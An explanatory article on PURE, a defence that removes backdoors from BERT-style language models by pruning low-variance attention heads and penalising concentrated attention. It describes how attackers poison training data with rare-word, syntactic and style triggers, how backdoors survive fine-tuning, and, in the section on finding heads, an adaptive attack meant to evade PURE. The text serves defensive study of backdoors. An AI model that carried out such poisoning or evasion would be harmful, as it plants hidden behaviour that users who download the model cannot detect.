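# PURE: defending language models against backdoors by pruning heads and normalizing attention

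## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. PURE is a method for removing backdoors from pre-trained language models, which developers train on large amounts of general text and other people download and adapt to their own tasks. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) presented it in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. PURE disables some of the model's attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, and then retrains the rest under a penalty that spreads attention more evenly.

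Backdoor attacks began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs to mislabel stop signs that had a yellow Post-it note on them, while losing less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures. They then retrained a backdoored classifier of American signs to recognize Swedish ones. The new classifier still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present, so part of the backdoor had survived the change of task.

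### A poisoned film-review model

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label any film review containing the rare word "bb" as positive. The attacker takes a public collection of reviews, inserts "bb" into half of the negative ones and relabels those as positive. The attacker then trains BERT, a 2018 language model widely used for classifying text, on the altered and untouched reviews together. The trained model classifies normal reviews by their content but labels reviews containing "bb" as positive. The attacker uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and a user downloads it and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on their own clean reviews. Zhao and colleagues built their first test model in much this way, using four rare words ("cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn") and reviews from the film site IMDB.

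A backdoor often survives the user's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights according to the errors the model makes on the user's reviews, and since "bb" almost never occurs there, the reviews contain almost no examples that contradict the planted association. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that fine-tuning barely changes a rare word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. A common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger because fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor, and because it would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, where someone would notice. In one of their examples, adding "bb" to a review that calls an action film a train wreck raised the model's confidence in the label "positive" from 0.11% to 100%.

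A backdoor doesn't always survive fine-tuning, because training on the user's reviews changes the other weights through which "bb" has its effect. In experiments by Kurita and colleagues, a simply poisoned model fine-tuned at a standard learning rate (the size of each training step) still gave the attacker's label to 100% of the negative reviews with a trigger. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and smaller batches of data, this fell to 39.5%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 91.5% to 89.5%. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, used twice that higher learning rate and found 12.0%, close to the 8.9% for an unpoisoned model. Vigorous fine-tuning alone can therefore remove a crude backdoor, and much of the later work on attacks has tried to make backdoors last.

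### How BERT turns a text into a label

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and puts an extra token called [CLS] in front. BERT-base, the standard version described in *BERT* (2018), represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and passes these lists through 12 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to each token's list, so the list accumulates contributions from every layer.

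The first part of each layer is attention, and BERT-base has 12 attention heads per layer, 144 in all. For every token, a head computes how much to draw on each token in the text. It does so by comparing two sets of vectors derived from the running representations, the queries Q and the keys K:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns any row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. For a text of n tokens, A is an n-by-n table in which each row holds one token's attention weights. The text "bad film to be honest" becomes seven tokens once BERT has added [CLS] and an end marker. A head that divides the attention of [CLS] evenly gives each of the seven a weight of about 0.14. Another head might give 0.9 to "bad" and 0.1 to the other six tokens combined. Each head then collects information from the tokens in these proportions and adds it to the running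 representation of [CLS].

A feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, follows attention. It processes each token's representation separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and compressing it again, then adds the result to the original representation. After the twelfth layer, a small classifier produces the label from the final representation of [CLS], so everything the model uses about a review has to reach that token.

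Information about the trigger "bb" can reach [CLS] only through attention heads. In backdoored models, some heads shift most of their attention to the trigger, an effect called attention focus drifting, so disabling those heads should block that information. But the embedding of "bb" may already carry a strong signal, and the feed-forward layers may turn a trace of "bb" into a shift towards "positive". If so, pruning heads could stop the backdoor from working while leaving most of it in the weights, where a remaining head might still activate it.

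### What the user has to work with

Zhao and colleagues assume the user has the suspect model, including its weights, and a clean labelled dataset for the task. The user does not know the trigger, the target class (the label the attacker wants) or anything else about the poisoning, and has no copy of the model that is known to be clean.

Most earlier defences either require more than this or have a different aim. Some look for triggers in incoming texts. ONION, for instance, uses the language model GPT-2 to find words that make a sentence improbable, so the user can delete them before classification. This works well for triggers like "bb" but fails when the trigger is a fluent sentence. Others try to detect whether a model has a backdoor, usually by searching for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger, and the user then discards the models that fail. Both approaches leave the backdoor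 in the weights, and a false alarm makes the user lose a good text or a good model.

Purification methods such as PURE change the model's weights. *Fine-mixing* (2022), a strong example, is for users who have downloaded a fine-tuned BERT from an untrusted source but can also get the clean original from its official repository. The method keeps a random share of the suspect weights, resets the others to their official values and fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. It also resets word embeddings that have changed suspiciously much given how often the words occur. In tests on seven backdoored models for SST-2, a standard dataset of short film-review sentences, the attack still worked on 100% of triggered texts after plain fine-tuning on the small dataset. Fine-mixing reduced the average to 16.64% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

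It is debatable how often a user lacks a clean copy of the model. That assumption seems strong for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the three models on which Zhao and colleagues tested PURE, because anyone can download the official weights. It is more plausible for specialized models. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could offer weights supposedly tailored to a particular domain, and there may be no trusted original of those.

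### The attacks and the two settings

Zhao and colleagues tested PURE against five attacks. The text version of BadNets, named after the image work, is the simple poisoning in the film-review example. Kurita and colleagues' RIPPLe adds a term to the attacker's training loss that reduces the conflict between the backdoor and the user's later fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' layer-wise poisoning (LWP) trains the backdoor into every layer, including the early ones that fine-tuning changes least. At the high learning rate that reduced the simple backdoor's success rate to 12.0%, LWP still succeeded on 56.5% of triggered texts. These three attacks all use rare words as triggers.

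The other two attacks insert no words. HiddenKiller, from Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Hidden Killer*, uses a sentence structure as its trigger. For example, it changes "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". StyleBkd, from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Mind the Style of Text!*, uses a writing style, and Zhao and colleagues chose the style of the Bible. Both pose a problem for a defence built on attention, because a trigger spread over a whole sentence has no single token that a head must attend to. Both are still used as tests. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) covers both, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) includes HiddenKiller and BadNets.

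How well an attack survives also depends on what the attacker knows about the user's data. Under full data knowledge, the attacker poisons the model with the dataset the user will later fine-tune on, which is possible when that dataset is public. Under domain shift, the attacker must use another dataset for a similar task. Zhao and colleagues always fine-tuned on SST-2. They poisoned with SST-2 for full data knowledge and with IMDB or Yelp reviews for domain shift. They ran HiddenKiller and StyleBkd only under full data knowledge, because the tools that rewrite the sentences work poorly on long reviews.

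Domain shift between the attacker's data and the user's generally makes an attack harder, but a user cannot rely on it. When Kurita and colleagues poisoned a model with IMDB reviews by the simple method and fine-tuned it on SST-2, the backdoor worked on only 14.5% of triggered texts. When they used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, it worked on all of them.

### Counting successes

Take a test set of 200 reviews, 100 negative and 100 positive, and an attacker whose target class is "positive". Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified reviews that the model labels correctly: 184 correct labels out of 200 make 92%. To measure the backdoor, the tester inserts the trigger into the 100 negative reviews and counts how many the model now labels positive. If there are 97, the label flip rate (LFR) is 97%. In general:

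LFR = (triggered texts from outside the target class that receive the target label) / (all triggered texts from outside the target class)

A defender wants a low LFR and high clean accuracy. Most other studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. Qi and colleagues computed ASR for HiddenKiller only on texts from outside the target class, in which case it equals the LFR. The two can differ if a tester also adds the trigger to the 100 positive reviews. If the model classified all of these as positive, the ASR would be 197 out of 200, or 98.5%.

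A defense shouldn't be expected to bring the LFR down to zero, because even a model without a backdoor mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones, and each mistake counts as a flip. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a clean BERT on SST-2, its LFR was 8.27% with BadNets' rare-word triggers, 17.80% on texts in Bible style and 25.47% on texts that HiddenKiller had restructured. They suggest that the rewriting loses some of the original meaning or produces text unlike the training data. An LFR of 25% would therefore be a poor result against BadNets but close to the best one can expect against HiddenKiller.

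### Fine-pruning

PURE borrows an idea from a defence for image and speech models that needs only the suspect model and clean data. Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a defender could remove those neurons without seeing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records the average activity of each neuron in one of the late layers, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data drops below a set limit. This removes neurons that neither kind of input uses first, then those that serve only the backdoor, and then those that the normal task needs.

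When pruning was allowed to lower accuracy by at most four percentage points, it cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, of a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and of a traffic-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%. The success rates fell sharply only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats their own pruning defence. It concentrates the backdoor and the normal task in the same neurons, so that no neurons relevant to the trigger stay dormant on clean inputs. To counter this attack, they added a second step, fine-tuning the pruned model on clean data, and called the combination fine-pruning.

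Before PURE, the evidence on whether the approach carries over to text was discouraging. In the SST-2 comparison in *Fine-mixing*, fine-pruning left the average attack success rate at 100%. But that version selected individual weights by size, whereas Liu and colleagues had selected neurons by activity, so the result is weak evidence about dormancy in language models. PURE applies the original reasoning to attention heads. It needs a substitute for dormancy because a head's attention weights sum to 1 on every text, with or without a trigger.

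## Attention measurements and the method built on them

### Drifting in backdoored and clean models

PURE builds on a pattern that Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) described in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* ("Trojaned" means backdoored). They trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers, about half of them backdoored, so they could compare the two groups. They trained 900 on IMDB reviews, 200 on SST-2, 200 on Yelp and 75 on Amazon reviews. The triggers were single characters, neutral words such as "entirely", or phrases of two or three words.

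Lyu and colleagues first recorded, for every token in an ordinary text, which token received each head's largest attention weight. If enough of the tokens had the same top target, and this happened in enough texts, they classed the head by the kind of token it focused on. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words such as "brilliant". Separator heads focus on commas, full stops, [CLS] or [SEP], the marker at the end of a text. Non-semantic heads focus on any other token. A head drifts if its focus moves to the trigger when the trigger is added to the text.

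The table gives the share of backdoored models, and then of clean models, that had at least one drifting head of each kind.

| Kind of head | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 86% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 0% |
| Semantic | 79% / 10% | 74% / 16% | 82% / 5% | 81% / 8% |
| Non-semantic | 81% / 18% | 81% / 28% | 89% / 12% | 91% / 28% |

Separator heads best distinguish backdoored from clean models, partly because Lyu and colleagues applied a stricter rule to them. A separator head's focus had to appear in more than 36 texts, while 5 were enough for the other kinds, which helps keep the figure for clean models low. They report that the gap between backdoored and clean models persists over a fairly wide range of thresholds. A backdoor can also work without a drifting separator head, since a fifth of the backdoored SST-2 models had none, yet the SST-2 backdoors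 succeeded on 99.99% of triggered texts on average.

Drifting affects a minority of heads. In the average backdoored IMDB model, 14 of 47 separator heads drifted, as did 5 of 7 semantic heads and 7 of 10 non-semantic heads. Separator heads occurred in every layer, but only those in the last few layers drifted. The trigger received an average attention weight of 0.67 in the drifting separator heads, compared with 0.00 in clean models.

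Earlier work on unpoisoned BERT suggests why separator heads might be easy to redirect. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], and that small changes in this attention barely affect the model's output. They suggest that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" when its usual function doesn't apply to the text. If so, a separator head that drifts resembles the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues pruned from image models, because it does little on ordinary text but becomes influential when the trigger appears. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) found a similar shift in models that combine images and text. In its comparison of 375 clean and 375 triggered inputs, attention moved from the token at the start of the text to the trigger "zzzz".

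In *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Wang and Arora (2025) studied theoretically how training could produce such a shift, using a model with one attention head and a linear classifier. In their artificial data, some tokens carry a signal for the true class and the others are noise. The attacker replaces some of the noise tokens with a trigger signal and flips the label. They proved that if the trigger is strong enough, the poisoned share of the data is small enough and training meets certain other conditions, the trained model will with high probability classify clean data correctly and triggered data wrongly. In simulations with 10% of the training examples poisoned, a trigger four times as strong as the normal signal reduced accuracy on triggered data to 0% and left clean accuracy at 100%, while a trigger as strong as the normal signal had no effect. With 40%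 poisoned, the stronger trigger also cut clean accuracy to 69.1%. The proof shows that attention can carry a backdoor, but it doesn't show where BERT's backdoors are, because a model with one head and no feed-forward layers has few other places for one.

### Finding the heads without the trigger

Lyu and colleagues knew the triggers when they measured drifting. For users who don't know them, they built a detector that inserts 5,486 neutral words into test sentences one at a time, combines the most promising ones into phrases, and checks whether any word or phrase that flips the labels also causes drifting. The detector classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly. But the models' word and phrase triggers also came from a list of neutral words, which probably made the search easier. The detector also cannot reproduce a trigger that consists of a sentence structure or a writing style, because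 it only inserts words.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a sign of drifting heads that they could detect using only clean text. Their pilot used the BERT model they had poisoned with four rare words and then fine-tuned on clean IMDB reviews. When they added "bb" to the text "bad film to be honest", "bb" received over 90% of the [CLS] attention in heads 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12 of the last layer.

To measure how concentrated a head's attention is, they used the variance of its [CLS] weights:

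Var = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

Here aⱼ is the weight that [CLS] gives to token j, and 1/n is the average weight, since the n weights sum to 1. The variance is 0 when every token gets the same weight and reaches its maximum, 1/n, when one token gets all the weight. A head's variance score is the average of this variance over many texts. Because the maximum depends on n, scores can be compared between heads on the same texts, but not between long reviews and short sentences.

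In the pilot, Zhao and colleagues averaged the variance score over 2,000 texts with n = 256, so the score could be at most 1/256, or about 0.0039. Head 6 of the last layer scored below 0.0005 on clean negative reviews and above 0.0035 on the same reviews with a trigger. Heads 8, 9, 11 and 12 showed a similar contrast. They inferred that a head with a low variance score on clean text is suspect, and that pruning such heads could weaken a backdoor whose trigger the user has never seen.

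A variance score of 0.0005 is low only by comparison. With n = 256, one token can hold 36% of the attention while the other 255 share the rest evenly, and the variance is still just under 0.0005. A separator head can therefore score low if [SEP] receives the largest weight but not most of the total. If [SEP] received nearly all of the [CLS] attention, the head would score high and PURE would prune it late or never, even if it drifted. The prevalence figures from Lyu and colleagues thus don't imply that drifting heads have low clean variance, and the evidence for that comes from the pilot.

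### How far low variance justifies suspicion

The pilot visualizes attention in one poisoned model with one family of triggers, and includes no clean model for comparison. A comparison is needed because broad [CLS] attention in the last layer is normal. In unpoisoned BERT, on passages of at most 128 tokens, Clark and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.89 nats for this attention, equivalent to an even split over about 49 tokens. They attribute this to BERT's original training, which included judging from [CLS] whether two passages belonged together, so the last layer gathers information from the whole input. Fine-tuning may change this, but a low score in the last layer is weak evidence of tampering when the user has no clean copy for comparison.

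Low variance may also mean that the task makes little use of a head. Pruning such a head removes none of the backdoor, but it barely lowers accuracy, so PURE can tolerate many false alarms. Missed heads are the greater problem. On clean text, head 11 gave most of its attention to "bad", a useful word for judging a film review, but when the trigger was present it gave most of its attention to "bb". Zhao and colleagues list this head among those with low scores on clean text, but later give it as an example of a head whose variance on clean text is too high for it to be pruned. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. A head can focus sharply on one text and still have a low average score, but then the pruning step would remove it.

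The score also uses only the [CLS] row of each attention table. A head in an early layer might copy information about "bb" into the representation of "film", and a later head might pass it from "film" to [CLS], without either head giving "bb" much attention from [CLS]. Lyu and colleagues considered attention from every token, so their definition could identify the early head, but a variance score based on [CLS] could not.

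In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed similarity between attention heads as a different sign of triggers spread over a whole sentence. For each pair of heads in a backdoored Llama 2 model, they computed the cosine similarity of the attention patterns, where 1 means identical in proportion. The 99th percentile of these similarities rose from 0.885 on clean inputs to 0.972 on triggered ones with HiddenKiller's sentence-structure trigger, and from 0.915 to 0.992 with BadNets. A sentence-level trigger can evidently change attention without concentrating it on one token, at least in this larger model of a different design.

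*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation, describes how an attacker can add a term to the training loss that makes chosen heads concentrate on the trigger, which raises the attack's success rate. An attacker who knew about PURE could try adding a second term that keeps the same heads' attention sharply focused when the input is clean. Their variance scores would then be high, and PURE would prune them last.

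### The algorithm

The user first divides the clean dataset into training, validation and test sets. PURE then proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on the training set in the ordinary way.
2. Run the result on the validation set and compute a variance score for each head.
3. Disable the head with the lowest score and measure accuracy on the validation set. Continue with the next lowest until accuracy falls below a threshold c.
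4. Return to the original download and disable the same heads there.
5. Fine-tune this pruned download on the training set with a penalty on concentrated [CLS] attention.

For SST-2, Zhao and colleagues used 60,570 sentences for training and 6,730 for validation, and set c to 85%. They ran the final fine-tuning for three passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 32, and kept the version with the best clean accuracy on the validation set.

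PURE uses the first fine-tuned model only to choose which heads to prune. It fine-tunes before choosing because a head's attention on film reviews depends partly on what the model has learned about the task. PURE computes the scores once, before any pruning, and doesn't retrain the model between removals. The extra work roughly doubles the running time. For a BERT with the BadNets backdoor, PURE took 2,009 seconds, compared with 1,039 for plain fine-tuning.

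To disable a head, Zhao and colleagues set both its attention weights and its part of the skip connection to zero. In BERT, the skip connection carries each token's existing representation past the attention step and adds it to the result, so information from the previous layer could otherwise bypass the disabled head. Lyu and colleagues had disabled drifting heads in the same way to measure those heads' effect on the output.

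The accuracy threshold c limits how much is pruned. Plain fine-tuning of a clean BERT reaches about 92% on SST-2, so a threshold of 85% allows a loss of about seven percentage points, which the second fine-tuning may recover. A lower threshold removes more heads. Zhao and colleagues mention the possibility of pruning 95% of the 144 heads, but this harms performance on clean text. Because c is an absolute accuracy, it has to suit the task. On a harder dataset where the model only reached 80%, a threshold of 85% would end the pruning after one head.

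### The penalty on concentrated attention

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for not stopping at pruning. The accuracy threshold ends it while some trigger-sensitive heads remain, and heads such as head 11 may never come up for removal. In the final fine-tuning, PURE therefore minimizes this loss:

Loss = cross-entropy + μ × Σₗ λₗ × Σₕ ‖aₗₕ‖₂

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence classifications. The vector aₗₕ contains the [CLS] attention weights of head h in layer l, and ‖aₗₕ‖₂ is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm is smallest, at 1/√n, when attention is spread evenly over all n tokens, and equals 1 when one token receives all the attention. μ sets the overall strength of the penalty on the norm, and λₗ sets its strength in each layer.

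To find λₗ, PURE computes −log₂ of the mean variance score of the heads that remain in the layer. It then rescales the layers' values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose three layers have mean scores of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002. Taking −log₂ gives about 10.97, 9.97 and 8.97, since each doubling of the variance lowers the result by 1, and rescaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0. The penalty is strongest in layers whose heads spread their attention widely on clean text. This is meant to limit drifting in those layers while letting heads in other layers keep the focus on meaningful words that the task requires.

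As a side effect of the rescaling, the layer with the highest mean variance receives no penalty. Pruning can also weaken a layer's penalty. If PURE removes heads 6, 8, 9 and 12 from the last layer because of their low scores, the mean variance of the remaining heads rises and λ for that layer tends to fall. Head 11, one of the heads the penalty is meant to restrain, could then face a weaker penalty than it would without pruning.

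Zhao and colleagues set μ to 0.15 for the three rare-word attacks and to 0.05 for HiddenKiller and StyleBkd. They chose these values by clean accuracy on the validation set, which a user can also measure. But a user doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, so they would have to choose μ without grouping models by attack type.

### Why PURE both removes and rewards low variance

The variance score and the norm in the penalty are two versions of the same measurement. Expanding the square in the variance formula, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1, gives:

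‖a‖₂² = 1/n + (n − 1) × Var

Zhao and colleagues don't state this identity, but it follows from their definitions. In a text of 256 tokens, a variance of 0.0005 gives a squared norm of 0.0039 + 255 × 0.0005 = 0.1314 and a norm of about 0.36. A variance of 0.0035 gives a squared norm of 0.8964 and a norm of about 0.95. Uniform attention would give a norm of 0.0625. With μ at 0.15 and λ at 1, a head with a norm of 0.36 adds 0.054 to the loss, and one with a norm of 0.95 adds 0.142. A correct classification made with 95% confidence has a cross-entropy of 0.051, so even a few heads add a substantial penalty.

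PURE prunes heads that have low variance on clean text, then trains the remaining heads to have low variance on clean text too. If the training succeeds, the remaining heads will also have the low variance that made the pruned heads suspect.

This can still be coherent, because the danger is a head's jump from broad attention on clean text to a sharp focus on the trigger. A low clean score in the downloaded model suggests that a head may make that jump, so the pruning step uses the score to choose among heads the task can do without. The penalty is meant to make it harder for the heads the task needs to focus sharply on any text. It may do this by shrinking the query and key vectors from which a head computes its attention. Suppose the score for "bb", before softmax turns scores into weights, is 8.4 higher than the score for each of the other 255 tokens. Then "bb" receives about 95% of the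 attention. If training halves the query vectors, the difference falls to 4.2 and the share of "bb" to about 21%.

But training might instead reduce the norm only for words in the user's own texts and leave the response to "bb" unchanged. Head 6 shows that a single head can have a low norm on clean reviews (roughly 0.36 or less) and a high one on triggered reviews (close to 0.95). The user's data contain no known triggers, so the loss doesn't directly measure attention to "bb".

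## Tests of the defence

### The original experiments

In the 2024 experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared PURE with plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning at 2.5 times the learning rate, and maximum-entropy fine-tuning (MEFT). MEFT, a 2023 method, first trains the model to be as undecided as possible between the labels, then fine-tunes it normally. It was the only other published method the researchers knew of that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. They ran each test with five random seeds and measured the results on 872 SST-2 sentences. About half of these are negative, so one percentage point of LFR is about four sentences.

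PURE had the lowest average LFR in 26 of the 27 combinations of three rare-word attacks, three models and three sources of poisoned data. The exception was LWP on RoBERTa with IMDB reviews, where PURE's LFR was 18.73%, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, compared with 14.10% for the higher learning rate. The table gives LFRs for some of these combinations and for the two sentence-level attacks. Its last column gives clean accuracy after plain fine-tuning and after PURE.

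| Model, attack, attacker's data | Plain fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | MEFT | PURE | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNets, IMDB | 83.18% | 38.46% | 20.14% | 9.53% | 92.84% / 91.46% |
| BERT, RIPPLe, SST-2 | 99.95% | 74.48% | 85.33% | 10.47% | 92.08% / 91.34% |
| BERT, LWP, IMDB | 98.27% | 85.96% | 88.46% | 14.57% | 92.29% / 90.65% |
| BERT, LWP, SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.07% | 90.00% / 88.89% |
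| DistilBERT, LWP, SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 99.95% | 76.21% | 89.45% / 86.72% |
| BERT, HiddenKiller, SST-2 | 41.73% | 33.35% | 49.16% | 34.53% | 91.94% / 91.55% |
| BERT, StyleBkd, SST-2 | 35.37% | 28.22% | 29.77% | 29.53% | 92.26% / 91.67% |

PURE's clear failure is against LWP under full data knowledge, where an attacker who controls the training and has the user's dataset still succeeds most of the time. The other defences do even worse. PURE's other drawbacks are modest. In the 27 rare-word settings, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average and by 2.8 at most. It takes twice as long as plain fine-tuning, which is only slightly worse than MEFT, at about 1.7 times as long.

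The higher learning rate was a fairly mild baseline. In 2021, Li, Song and colleagues had used twice that rate and cut the success rate of a simple rare-word backdoor to 12.0%. More aggressive fine-tuning without pruning might therefore have defended against BadNets nearly as well as PURE.

### Comparison with an unpoisoned model

Against BadNets with IMDB reviews, PURE's result of 9.53% was close to the 8.27% of a clean BERT after plain fine-tuning, so the backdoor had almost no remaining effect. Against HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, PURE's results were well above the clean model's 25.47% and 17.80% and no better than those with the higher learning rate.

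PURE also makes a clean model worse at classifying these rewritten sentences. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to an unpoisoned BERT, the LFR rose to 30.28% for HiddenKiller's sentences and 23.22% for Bible style. The LFR of a backdoored model treated with PURE was only 4.3 and 6.3 points higher. With the higher learning rate, the gap between backdoored and clean models was 7.9 and 8.7 points. PURE may have removed more of the backdoor than the higher learning rate did, but added ordinary errors that cancelled the gain. The evidence is weak, since some of these averages have standard deviations of almost 4 points over five runs.

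### Pruning and the penalty on their own

If a backdoor depends on the low-variance heads, pruning them should remove it reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested this on BERT by running each of PURE's steps alone. The table gives average LFRs and standard deviations.

| Attack, attacker's data | Pruning only | Penalty only | Both (PURE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Yelp | 52.94% ± 41.89 | 10.33% ± 0.63 | 9.53% ± 0.44 |
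| RIPPLe, SST-2 | 25.70% ± 9.34 | 11.35% ± 0.36 | 10.47% ± 1.15 |
| LWP, IMDB | 21.07% ± 18.83 | 83.55% ± 5.33 | 14.57% ± 3.13 |
| LWP, Yelp | 61.82% ± 19.72 | 53.51% ± 13.72 | 16.87% ± 2.23 |
| LWP, SST-2 | 97.76% ± 2.50 | 100% ± 0.00 | 71.07% ± 3.32 |
| HiddenKiller, SST-2 | 35.56% ± 0.67 | 40.05% ± 1.82 | 34.53% ± 0.91 |
| StyleBkd, SST-2 | 27.43% ± 2.41 | 34.02% ± 1.80 | 29.53% ± 2.16 |

Against BadNets and RIPPLe, the penalty alone matched PURE in all six settings, so removing the suspect heads was unnecessary. Pruning alone was also erratic. Its standard deviation over five runs was 41.89, so the backdoor must have been weak in some runs and strong in others. The low-variance heads evidently weren't the only way "bb" could change the label.

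The penalty acts directly on attention, so its success fits the idea that these backdoors work through attention. But the penalty also forces the whole model to adjust during fine-tuning, which might disrupt a fragile backdoor anywhere in the model. Two controls would have been useful, but Zhao and colleagues report neither. One is a penalty on something other than attention that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount. The other is pruning the same number of randomly chosen heads.

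Defending against LWP required both pruning and the attention penalty. The penalty alone left a high LFR and reduced clean accuracy to about 87%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the low-variance heads stay in the model, their layers receive a stronger penalty, which spreads attention so evenly that the heads no longer pick out meaningful words. LWP trains the backdoor into every layer, which may be why neither step was enough alone. How much a backdoor depends on particular heads seems to vary with how the attacker trained it.

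The results for sentence-level triggers are harder to reconcile with attention focus drifting. The penalty alone barely improved on plain fine-tuning, as expected when there is no single token to focus on. Yet pruning low-variance heads lowered the LFR, and against StyleBkd it did slightly better than PURE. Those heads may carry information about style, or removing many heads and retraining may disturb the weights much as a high learning rate does.

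Zhao and colleagues also varied PURE's two settings. In pruning-only tests with accuracy thresholds from 95% down to 55%, lower thresholds tended to reduce the LFR but also clean accuracy. In penalty-only tests with μ from 0.15 to 1.35, a stronger penalty could raise the LFR and lower clean accuracy, because a model with overly even attention makes more ordinary mistakes, some of which count as flips. They did not include 0.05, the value they used against HiddenKiller and StyleBkd, in the penalty-only tests. They also did not report testing the full method against those two attacks at 0.15, the value they used against rare-word attacks.

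### Other rules for choosing heads

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* comes closer to testing whether low variance is a good reason to remove a head. Despite its title, it covers only BERT. It compares six pruning rules against HiddenKiller and StyleBkd on SST-2:

- Gradient-based pruning removes the heads whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean data, which suggests that the task depends on them least.
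- A variant adds penalties during fine-tuning that push weights towards zero.
- Layer-wise pruning removes the lowest-variance heads in each layer, from 20% of them in the early layers to 80% in the deepest.
- Randomized pruning removes heads at random several times and combines the resulting models.
- Reinforcement-learning pruning usually removes the lowest-variance head but sometimes picks one at random.
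- Bayesian pruning removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty, estimated by randomly switching off parts of the model.

Gradient-based pruning did best against HiddenKiller, with an LFR of 31.71%, and reinforcement-learning pruning did best against StyleBkd, with 28.11%. Pruning low-variance heads in each layer gave similar results to pruning heads at random, with 37.35% against 37.54% on HiddenKiller and 33.01% against 32.31% on StyleBkd. Averaging several models may have helped the random method, and the layer-wise method prunes a fixed share of heads in each layer, whereas PURE ranks all heads together. Still, these results provide no evidence that low variance identifies the heads that matter for a sentence-level backdoor.

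The paper isn't an independent test of PURE. Its averages for PURE and the other three baselines match the 2024 table to two decimal places, and so do all but one of the standard deviations, so they appear to be copied. The paper also describes the reverse data split, with 6,730 sentences for testing and 872 for validation. If that description is right, the new methods and PURE were tested on different sentences, and a lead of two or three points over PURE is weak evidence that the new methods are better.

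### A test with more kinds of sentence-level trigger

Jin and colleagues tested PURE on a broader range of attacks. They used BERT and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences and the topics of news reports. One of their five attacks inserts rare words, and another substitutes synonyms. The other three use HiddenKiller's sentence structure, exclamatory sentences, or text rewritten by ChatGPT. MEFT had a lower ASR than PURE in 18 of the 20 settings. The table gives averages over the five attacks, and its last column shows the defence that Jin and colleagues propose.

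| Model and task | No defence | MEFT | PURE | Head alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 94.2% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| BERT, news topics | 95.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 2, sentiment | 86.2% | 25.0% | 35.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2, news topics | 79.6% | 25.8% | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The paper explains PURE's weakness by saying that sentence-level triggers spread out attention, which leaves less drifting for PURE to prevent. The results partly support this, since for each model and task, PURE did better against both word-level attacks than against any sentence-level one. But MEFT also beat PURE in all eight word-level settings, which spread-out attention can't explain.

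The Llama results provide little evidence about PURE as published. Llama 2 has no [CLS] token, which PURE needs for both of its steps, and Jin and colleagues do not say what they used instead. They give only one setting for PURE, an accuracy threshold of 85%, but eight of their ten backdoored Llama models had a clean accuracy below 85% before any pruning. If validation accuracy was similar, PURE's rule would have stopped the pruning after one head.

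Their own defence builds on the finding that triggers make the attention patterns of different heads more alike. They give each head a safety score:

S = 1 − [0.7 × (highest similarity to any other head) + 0.3 × (relative importance)]

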